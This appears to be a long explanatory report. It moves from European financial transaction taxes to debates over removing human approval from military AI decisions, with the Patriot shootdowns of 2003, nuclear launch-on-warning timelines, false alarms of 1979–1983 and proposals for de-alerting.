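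The ECB credited the market-maker exemption for the steady spreads. Fast traders can also avoid the French tax because it applies only to the shares a buyer has gained by the end of the day. Someone who buys 10,000 shares in the morning and sells 10,000 in the afternoon pays nothing. Most derivatives are also exempt. Coelho, who studied the French tax, found that traders no longer typically respond by moving trades abroad, because they have so many other ways to avoid paying.

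### Charging for cancelled orders

Both countries also separately tax high-frequency trading, targeting orders that traders quickly change or cancel. Italy charged 0.02 percent until the end of 2025 and now charges 0.04 percent. At that rate, cancelling a taxable order for €100,000 of shares costs €40, about twice what a sniper would typically earn on a trade of that size.

The levy has the same weakness as a minimum resting time, because it can fall on a market maker that cancels a stale quote but not on a sniper whose order succeeds.

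Arenas says that the French version raises no money and that traders avoid it by moving abroad. Zero revenue could also mean that traders stopped cancelling orders so quickly, which was the tax's purpose. Coelho found that high-frequency trading on regulated exchanges reacted far more strongly to the taxes than any other kind of trading, with an elasticity (a measure of how sharply trading falls as a tax rises) of about −135. This suggests that the taxes discouraged some fast trading, at least on those exchanges.

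### The European Union's joint tax

The European Commission proposed an EU-wide financial transaction tax in 2011. When governments could not agree, it proposed a version in 2013 for 11 willing countries, with minimum rates of 0.1 percent on shares and bonds and 0.01 percent on derivatives. Estonia dropped out in 2016. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* explains that the plan needed the unanimous agreement of the participating countries, which it never got.

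Unanimity gives a veto to whichever country expects to lose the most business. France and Italy also had less need of a deal once each found it could tax its own companies' shares without one. But they could not safely tax derivatives alone. In its reply to Arenas, the French ministry said that doing so could drive trading out of France, because a derivative is a contract and traders can easily find a partner elsewhere. The ministry said it would support a European tax modelled on the French one.

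In October 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal becomes formal only when it appears in the EU's Official Journal, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The European Parliament's *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026), a resolution adopted on 7 July, still refers to the withdrawal as an announcement. According to the resolution, at least seven member states have their own taxes and have not coordinated the rates or the rules.

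Some of those national taxes are rising. The table combines the French ministry's figures with notices from two securities depositories, Clearstream's *France* (2025) and LuxCSD's *Italy* (2026).

| Country | Rate on share purchases | Last known change |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.5% | cut from 1% in October 1986 |
| France | 0.4% | raised from 0.3% in April 2025 |
| Italy, on a regulated market | 0.2% | raised from 0.1% in January 2026 |
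| Italy, elsewhere | 0.4% | raised from 0.2% in January 2026 |
| Spain | 0.2% (June 2025) | – |
| Germany, Netherlands | none (June 2025) | – |

France's tax raised €1.5 billion in 2024. The ministry opposes a further increase because it expects trading to fall. In October 2025, two members of parliament proposed matching Britain's 0.5 percent rate but did not bring their amendment to a vote. Still, France and Italy have both raised their rates without the protection of a joint tax, which would seem reckless judging only by Sweden's experience.

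### What traders cannot take with them

A unilateral friction lasts when it applies to something that traders need and cannot get elsewhere. Investors in Swedish shares could switch from a Stockholm broker to a London one, and bond traders could switch almost at once from a taxed contract to an untaxed one. But investors must use the British register to become the registered owners of a British company's shares.

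Taxes on ownership raise steady revenue because long-term investors need ownership and so pay the tax. These taxes often miss the fastest trading because a trader who sells by the evening has little use for ownership. Snipers do need access to the computer that matches orders, and a speed bump or batch auction applies there. But they need that access only while other investors keep sending orders to that computer.

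## Combat at machine speed and the case against human pauses

A market maker that cancels a quote too late usually loses a small sum and keeps trading, but a ship that fires too late at an incoming missile may sink. Opposing armed forces also have no exchange to slow them both down, so a commander who makes a weapon wait for a person's approval slows only their own side. Some officers and technology companies argue that armed forces will soon have to give up such delays. They draw on the ideas of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist who died in 1997.

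### Boyd's loop

Boyd described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, known as the *OODA loop*. In the popular version, the opponent who goes through the cycle faster wins.

Richards rejects this reading in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), writing that Boyd never drew the circle and never claimed that going round it faster was decisive. The second point is hard to reconcile with Boyd's own briefing charts. In one, reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), Boyd advises fighters to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". But he adds that it is better to get inside the adversary's loop, by which he meant changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand it. Deception and an irregular rhythm can do that as well as quick action.

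Boyd drew the OODA loop only once, in the mid-1990s, and his sketch is much more complicated than a circle. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he builds orientation from cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the process of analysing and combining them. Actions can follow directly from orientation without an explicit decision, as when a trained pilot turns without stopping to choose. Boyd's model therefore gives a reason to drop formal approval steps, but only for people who already understand the situation.

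Understanding an opponent better can also make up for being slower. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical side that has slower decision loops but can see how its faster opponent interprets events. The slower side keeps the initiative because it controls the pace and shape of the action, though it could lose that control if it doesn't press its advantage.

The circle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting describes large forces especially badly. Richards quotes the British officer Jim Storr, who estimated that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. If the division had to finish each step before starting the next, its loop would last 36 hours. In the Gulf War, divisions reacted far faster than that because they observed, oriented and acted continuously and made decisions only occasionally. A pause to check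 one decision therefore doesn't have to stop everything else.

### The hyperwar argument

In a 2017 article, the retired US Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, predicted a new kind of war. *Hyperwar* (Steel, 2021) quotes their definition of it as "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. Their argument for expecting such a war, which others have since developed, has four steps.

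1. Machines can get through the loop far faster than people.
2. A side that waits for a person's approval can go no faster than that person.
3. The slower side loses.
4. Armed forces will therefore drop human approval or lose to those that have.

Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, point out that people decide slowly and make more mistakes when tired, while software can be copied cheaply and doesn't tire. They also expect machines to coordinate many weapons at once, so that a small force could strike one point before the enemy can reinforce it. This advantage comes from handling thousands of decisions together, and a human commander could set the overall aim without interfering with it.

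The second step is clearest in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, "but it cannot compress the human decision process". This is nearly true by definition if a person must approve each action separately.

The third step is the weak one. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain warned that forces with too much human control would "suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops", but he cited no battle in which this had happened. He also had a commercial interest in the prediction. Still, he warned that removing human control too soon would endanger safety, thought people might keep pulling the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in small conflicts, and left the decision to start a war to humans.

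### How much time each task allows

Whether a slower side loses depends on the task and on what happens if the person overseeing the weapon does nothing. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon does not fire until somebody approves. With a person *on the loop*, it fires unless somebody stops it, so the human check adds no delay but works only if the person is quick enough.

| Task | Time for the decision | Where a human check fits |
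|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence against a missile | Under 7 seconds (invented example below) | Before the attack, when the crew switches the weapon on |
| Patriot crew facing a suspected missile | About 60 seconds in one case in 2003 | During the attack, if the crew can get useful information in time |
| Drone with a jammed radio link | None once the link fails | Before the link fails |
| Choosing targets from intelligence | Seconds to days, depending on whether the target moves | Before each strike, given enough reviewers |
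| Operation by an army division | About 36 hours on Storr's reckoning | During planning |

If a ship's last-resort gun has a range of 2 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in under 7 seconds, so a sailor who needs 10 seconds to approve the shot is too late. The hyperwar argument is right about this case, and navies acted on it long ago. The American Phalanx gun can detect a target by radar, classify it as a threat and fire automatically. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among several systems with autonomous functions that the United States and others have fielded for decades. The crew still decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and often has plenty of time to check for friendly aircraft first.

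Husain and Allen note that remotely piloted drones suffer from both signal delay and jamming. Signal delay makes high-speed air combat difficult, and a faster decision-maker would help there. In a simulated dogfight that Steel describes, an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot. Deciding faster doesn't help a remote pilot whose link is jammed, because the order can't get through. A person can choose the target before the link fails, but can't then call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

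When staff choose targets from intelligence reports, the difficulty is often the number of decisions rather than the time available for each. Suppose a computer proposes 1,000 fixed targets a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 167 hours a day, which is enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. An army can hire more reviewers, though extra sailors would not help with the missile. Even with enough reviewers, the computer may have drawn on more data than any of them could read, and ten minutes may be too long if the target is a moving vehicle.

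A ten-minute check adds less than half a percent to the 36 hours Storr gives for a division's operation. Waiting can even help. Richards notes that fighters in unconventional wars often slow the tempo deliberately, and that carmakers have developed cars faster by delaying design decisions until they were sure they would not have to revisit them. Launching nuclear weapons on warning is an exception among strategic choices, because leaders may have only minutes to decide.

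The Cipher Brief's best numbers come from computer security. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. The average fell below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, and the trackers projected that it would fall below one hour before the end of 2026. Defenders who have a day can spend an hour reviewing a repair, but they would not have time for that review if attacks came within an hour. Defenders can also usually undo a bad repair, so the case for letting a machine install repairs is stronger than the case for letting it choose whom to bomb.

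### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval, and in its automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that one of its engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

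Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* reports that a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery fired, and both airmen died. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules, and that a failure of the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had contributed to the accident.

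More time would have helped the crew only if they could have used it to identify the object. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in autonomous mode because of a problem with its communications equipment. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak links even to its own headquarters.

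After the Tornado shootdown, commanders introduced a deliberate delay. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile on a battery's screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The battery was still in automatic mode, so returning the launchers to ready made it fire. The interceptor found no missile and instead destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

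This delay failed because the commanders applied it to the launcher rather than to the decision to fire, and the order that ended the pause also removed the last human check. If the computer had been in semi-automatic mode, the operators would still have had to decide whether to fire after that order.

The Air Force then imposed a much stricter rule, under which Patriot batteries needed its specific permission to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

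The automatic system had a strong record against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and two were mistakenly engaged, or about one in 20,000. That error rate is low, but the mistakes made up two of the eleven engagements in Hawley's count. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate computer will fire at friends in a large share of its few engagements.

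A 2003 Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted more human control. It had found that the Army trained operators to trust the software, a design that suited heavy missile attacks but not the war they were fighting.

Hawley doubts that putting a person at the controls is enough. A general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The Army added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer, but it did not make training much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests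 of Patriot's software upgrades.

*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot shootdowns and the American cruiser Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly to the way the military buys and develops software. On the same reasoning, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Pentagon to certify autonomous systems before it awards contracts, because a weapon's design largely determines how well anyone can oversee it in use. This development delay could put off a weapon's arrival by months, but it would not slow the crew in combat.

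### Speed without understanding

The hyperwar argument depends on the assumption that the faster decision is at least as good as the slower one. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, disputes this. A side may move through its own decision loop so quickly that it loses track of what the enemy is doing, when it would gain more by acting at the right moment. Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots in a dogfight applies to a whole war, in which many people decide at different speeds and a false report at one level can mislead people at the levels above.

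Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI can't reliably handle orientation, because war is full of new situations and opponents who react, while machine learning draws its conclusions from past data. He also thinks that limiting automation to small tactical decisions won't contain its effects, since a minor clash can have large political consequences. His case is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how human and machine commanders perform. He accepts that automation is generally an asset when information is good and the judgment required is fairly predictable. Those conditions fit defending a ship against a missile in an empty sea much better than they fit running a campaign.

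Fast systems may also trigger each other. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called a system *tightly coupled* when one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to recover from a failure. Two opposing forces operating automatically could form such a system, even if each worked as its designers intended.

The best-known test of this fear is a RAND Corporation wargame, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. According to Daniels, the game showed that widespread use of AI and autonomous systems could cause unintended escalation. Machine-speed decisions escalated the crisis faster and weakened deterrence, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

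A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is, because the outcome depends on the scenario and on the rules for how the machines behave. This wargame is still useful against the hyperwar argument, which covers only the danger of being slower than the enemy. If two fast forces can accidentally start a war that harms them both, the choice to automate starts to resemble an assurance game, which gives both sides a reason to negotiate. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

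### Rules on paper and review in practice

Hawley writes that American rules have required "positive human control" of automated air defences since about the late 1990s. He says nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and it has had little effect on how the military builds or uses these systems. Officials consider the requirement met if a person is at the console. The Air Force's rule on Patriot, still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017, is far more definite because it names who must approve each shot.

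Israel's reported use of AI targeting in Gaza shows how human review can remain in place but lose its purpose. The Cipher Brief relays reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that generated lists of targets. Junior operators were reportedly under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to verify. This account is second-hand and relies on journalists' sources. If it is accurate, the review caught few errors. The account does not mention a faster enemy system that forced the pace.

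Human review can become meaningless outside combat, even when reviewers are under no time pressure. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access, Microsoft had American "digital escorts" enter code changes for cheaper engineers in China who maintained government systems. The escorts often lacked the skill to understand the changes and check them, according to ProPublica's 2025 investigation, which The Cipher Brief also describes.

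A review that is only a formality is the worst arrangement under the break-even rule, because it still takes time but hardly reduces the chance of an error. The Cipher Brief suggests either giving reviewers enough time and a narrow enough task to review properly, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls for that.

Human review has not shrunk everywhere. Lavender's operators reportedly did less checking than their role implied, but the US military added checks to Patriot after it killed friendly airmen. The Patriot case counts against the claim that competition steadily removes human steps, because the Air Force tightened control in the middle of a war. However, Iraq had few missiles left to fire, and the same rule might have been too dangerous to keep against a stronger enemy.

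Much of the pressure to remove human steps comes from guesses about rivals. The Cipher Brief says that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but its supporting figures cover software attacks, not weapons. Elsewhere it says only that adversaries "may not accept" a human limit. In 2017 Husain cited China's plan to become the dominant AI power by 2030, but that is a goal for developing technology, not evidence of whether Chinese commanders will let a weapon fire without approval.

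### How to tell whether slowness lost a battle

The slower side's defeat alone doesn't prove the third step of the hyperwar argument, because the winner may also have had better sensors, more ammunition or better-trained crews. Richards cites Stephen Biddle's finding that since 1900 the larger force has won about 60 percent of the time, and the more technologically advanced force only about half the time. These figures don't measure decision speed, but they give reason to doubt that any single advantage decides battles.

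Better evidence would come from the weapons' records. For each target, investigators would need to know when the sensors detected it, when the computer sent the approval request, when the person answered and when the chance to fire ended. They could then compare the number of targets that escaped during the wait with the number of mistaken shots it prevented. Ordinary battle reports probably miss many cases of both kinds, much as an exchange's order book omits traders who arrived too late.

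An armed force could also run the same exercise many times, choosing at random whether crews need approval before they fire. The exercise would have to include many friendly aircraft, because the automatic mode would look almost perfect if nearly everything in the air were an enemy missile. The crews in Iraq faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile they engaged.

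## How long leaders have to decide on nuclear launch

A Patriot crew in 2003 had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire at a suspected missile. A US president warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have 2 to 12 minutes, depending on the estimate, to decide whether to launch on warning, that is, before the warheads land.

### The clock for an attack from Russia

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimates what would happen in those minutes. He had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, American ICBMs kept in underground silos.

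| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while radars confirm the attack |
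| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | The ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The briefing lasts one minute and has to cover each option and how many civilians it would kill. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

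A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Blair's sequence, the first ICBM leaves its silo 5 minutes after the president decides. To launch before the submarine's missile landed, the president would therefore have to decide by minute 10, which is when the briefing ends, leaving no time to think.

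However, the first submarine missiles might not be aimed at the silos. In the 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. In their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater worried more that submarine missiles would destroy the radars and command posts that the president relied on.

### Why the estimates run from 2 minutes to 12

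A 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero, quoted in Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, gives leaders "at most twelve minutes" to decide on a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts put the time at less than 10 minutes. Blair gave a maximum of 10 in a 2017 Japan Times article, but his later timeline allows only 7 for deliberation. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves the president 2 or 3 minutes at best.

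The estimates differ partly because they start counting at different points. In Blair's timeline, the president has 7 minutes after the briefing, 8 including the briefing, and as many as 13 if officers reach the president as early as possible. Lewis's figure is low because he first subtracts the time officials need to confirm that the attack is real.

The estimates also depend on how long a launch takes. Brown and Lewis allow 2 minutes for ICBMs. An old study by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, published by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed 11 minutes for the crews and another 4 to decode and send the order. The total of 15 minutes is half of the missiles' flight time. Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s, replied that the crews needed 3 minutes at most. All these figures describe procedures on paper or in exercises, but in a real attack the president might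 be asleep, travelling or on a bad phone line.

### Why a state would plan to launch so fast

Silos don't move, so an attacker knows where to aim. Around 1970, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough accurate warheads to destroy most of the Minuteman force on the ground. If the United States launched the missiles on warning of an attack, those warheads would hit empty silos. The veteran official Paul Nitze saw two alternatives, gaining the ability to strike first or moving all the missiles to sea. He thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but feared that the United States might be forced into it.

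Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the mere ability to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack "relatively risky and unattractive". This is the best argument for having that ability, because it can deter an attack even if no president would ever use it. An attacker still has to consider that the silos may be empty by the time its missiles arrive.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack. William Odom, a colonel on Carter's White House staff, wanted to drop launch on warning from the war plan in 1979. He thought the warning systems were too unreliable, and pointed out that many of the American missiles saved by a fast launch would hit silos that the Soviets had just emptied.

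### An option and a policy

People often argue about whether the United States has a launch-on-warning policy without agreeing on what that means. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) distinguishes the ability to launch on warning, which both the United States and Russia have kept, from a commitment to do so, which both have avoided. President Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would not "rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about it.

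The distinction between having launch on warning as an option and having it as the plan matters, but it may not hold in a real alarm. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and says the whole command system was geared to that timing. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes a mindset in which the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing. Winnefeld once commanded NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and had observed many exercises. A president who has rehearsed little and hears only those two choices may treat launch on warning as the plan.

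### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the American warning system, satellites detect the heat of a launch, and minutes later radars should detect the missiles themselves. Because the two systems detect different signs of an attack, an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

The table lists the American alarms whose exact times appear in declassified or official records. The 1980 times come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter. The 1979 time comes from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

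| Date | What failed | How long it lasted | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack fed the live display | 8 minutes until NORAD ruled out an attack | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 28 May 1980 | A fault in a NORAD communications computer | 6 seconds | Staff saw at once that it was an anomaly |
| 3 June 1980 | The same computer | 32 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
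| 6 June 1980 | The same computer | 17 minutes | Sensors showed nothing |

During the November alarm, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But according to a declassified memo held by the National Security Archive, no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and nobody ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert.

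A faulty 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, saw 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes it had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs that had already landed. NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, never showed an attack. Engineers installed a software correction, but it failed to catch the same error three days later.

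During one of these alarms, Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes this story from the memoir of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, and dates it to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

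### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. They had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, which looked like the glow of missile engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within minutes that the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack, as Kimball recounts. Petrov later said that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, but he had no independent confirmation when he made his decision.

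In January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It set off the Russian warning system, and Brown and Lewis report that aides brought President Yeltsin the suitcase used to command nuclear forces. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended after several minutes, when the rocket's path showed it was not heading for Russia. The timings for both cases are less certain than those for the American ones because they rest largely on later accounts by people involved.

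### What the minutes were worth

The 3 June alarm lasted 32 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight. That figure overstates how slow the system was, because the duty officers, who could see the sensor readings on the same boards as the false numbers, suspected an error from the start. As in the Patriot case, a delay exposes a false alarm only if new evidence arrives in the meantime, preferably from an instrument that can't share the first one's fault.

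Some alarms left much less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. Odom told Brzezinski that the 4 a.m. call had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four went on to a more serious stage that brought in senior commanders, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. These counts don't give a probability of accidental war.

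If each of the four serious alarms had a 10 percent chance of leading to a launch, all four would still have ended safely about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66). If the chance was 1 percent, they would have ended safely 96 percent of the time. Four safe endings are too few to distinguish between these risks, even though one is ten times the other. Counting all 147 alarms would easily rule out a 10 percent chance, but most of them never came close to reaching anyone who could order a launch.

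The alarms also happened in different conditions, and engineers changed the system after several of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He describes a "catch 22 of close calls", because each one can be evidence that the safeguards work or that the world has been lucky. Nobody outside government has a full list of the alarms. The public learned of the one on 28 May 1980 only decades later, and Soviet records are mostly closed.

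### Forces that can afford to wait

A state has a *secure second strike* if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. For example, if a country's only nuclear weapons were 100 missiles in silos, and an attack would destroy 90 of them, waiting would leave it with 10, so its leaders would feel strong pressure to launch on warning. If it also had 100 missiles on submarines that the enemy couldn't find, waiting would leave it with 110. It would still lose 90, but the attacker would gain very little, because 110 missiles could devastate any country.

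In Blair's timeline, American submarines don't begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. The submarines don't need to fire before impact, like Schelling's duellist who is sure of living long enough to shoot back.

But surviving missiles are useless if nobody is alive to order their launch. Winnefeld warns that if the president died before acting, it would be very hard to get a valid order from a successor. Ford, writing in 2010, thought that stronger command and communications might give the United States a credible option to ride out an attack, "arguably for the first time in decades". If he was right, the country had spent billions on submarines that could launch after an attack without making sure that its leaders could wait that long to decide.

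### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to solve this problem with a system called Perimeter, which it approved in 1974 and deployed in 1985, according to Brown and Lewis, who rely on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Perimeter used missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and were kept in very strong silos. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch these missiles, which would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining ICBMs.

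In Hoffman's account, people still made the final decision, although the system is often described as automatic. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and could wait to see whether anything exploded. This reverses the usual argument for automation, which is that machines help people act sooner.

There is much better evidence that Perimeter existed than that it made anyone more patient. Its design clearly suits retaliation after an attack, but the National Security Archive notes that only Russian declassification could settle how the system developed, and no leader is known to have waited during an alarm because of it. The Soviet Union also kept improving its ability to launch fast. Ford reports that it completed its network of warning satellites in 1987, two years after Perimeter entered service, and had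 practised launching large forces on warning by 1988. Perimeter seems to have been a backup for launch on warning rather than a replacement. Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States still keeps the option to launch its ICBMs before an attack lands. Under 2013 guidance, the Pentagon was to look for ways to reduce the role of this option in its plans while keeping the ability to use it. American bombers have been off daily alert since 1991.

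Russia is more explicit. The National Security Archive reads President Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting a plan to strike back on warning. The nuclear doctrine he signed in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it. That permits a launch before impact but doesn't require one.

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could only have retaliated slowly. The Pentagon says that China is now moving towards what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning, with infrared satellites, large ground radars and hundreds of new silos. Launching on warning would not in itself break China's promise, provided the warning was correct. China accepted a slower response unilaterally for decades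 and suffered no nuclear attack. If the Pentagon is right, it is giving up that delay at a time when its forces are larger and harder to destroy than ever.

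## Taking nuclear weapons off alert and the fear of a race back

A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China did for decades, can't launch them on a false alarm. The United States and Russia could use this or other methods to put a deliberate delay between a president's order and a launch, a change known as *de-alerting*. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, estimated that the two countries then had about 1,800 warheads ready to launch at short notice. The main objection to de-alerting is that both sides would race to undo the delay in a crisis, and that this race could start a war.

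### Ways to slow a launch

Many of the proposals to take nuclear weapons off alert date from the 1990s. Karas (2001) assessed the main ones in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

| Measure | Delay it adds | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for a large number | Sample inspections and sensors on silo doors |
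| Disable ignition or guidance | Hours, or days at most | Inspections, though a hidden backup part could defeat them |
| Block silo lids, for example with rocks | Hours, if it works | Inspections, since satellites could mistake fake rocks for real ones |
| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | Ask a chosen submarine to surface |
| Keep submarines in range but less ready | Probably hours | No reliable way |
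| Drop launch on warning from war plans | None, as the weapons stay ready | No reliable way |

Russia could check on U.S. submarines by naming one at any time. The United States would have it surface within a few hours, and observers would fly out, confirm its position, and wait before reporting it. The other submarines would stay hidden.

Removing warheads adds the longest delay but creates new risks. A few storage sites would make an easy target for a surprise attack, while many small ones would be harder to guard against theft. Inspectors also couldn't rule out spare warheads hidden somewhere else.

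Karas looked for a measure that each side could see and afford, that left neither side's forces more exposed, that both could undo in about the same time, and that would not delay arms reduction treaties. He found none that convincingly met all these conditions.

It is especially hard to make both countries take equally long to return to alert because their forces differ. Karas quotes Blair's estimate that the United States would need years to put warheads back on all its land-based missiles, because it had too little equipment and too few trained crews. Many Russian missiles carried six or ten warheads, so Russia would regain more firepower with each missile it restored. The United States, however, could put its bombers back on alert within days.

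### How a race could start

In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, Bailey and Barish (1998) warn of a "regeneration race". If a crisis begins after both sides have taken their missiles off alert, whoever finishes restoring its forces first may briefly be able to disarm the other, because missiles that are ready to fire can destroy missiles that aren't. Each side therefore has a reason to start early, and in secret if possible. When one side detects the other's preparations, it may take them for the start of an attack. The side that is ahead also has a reason to strike before it loses its lead.

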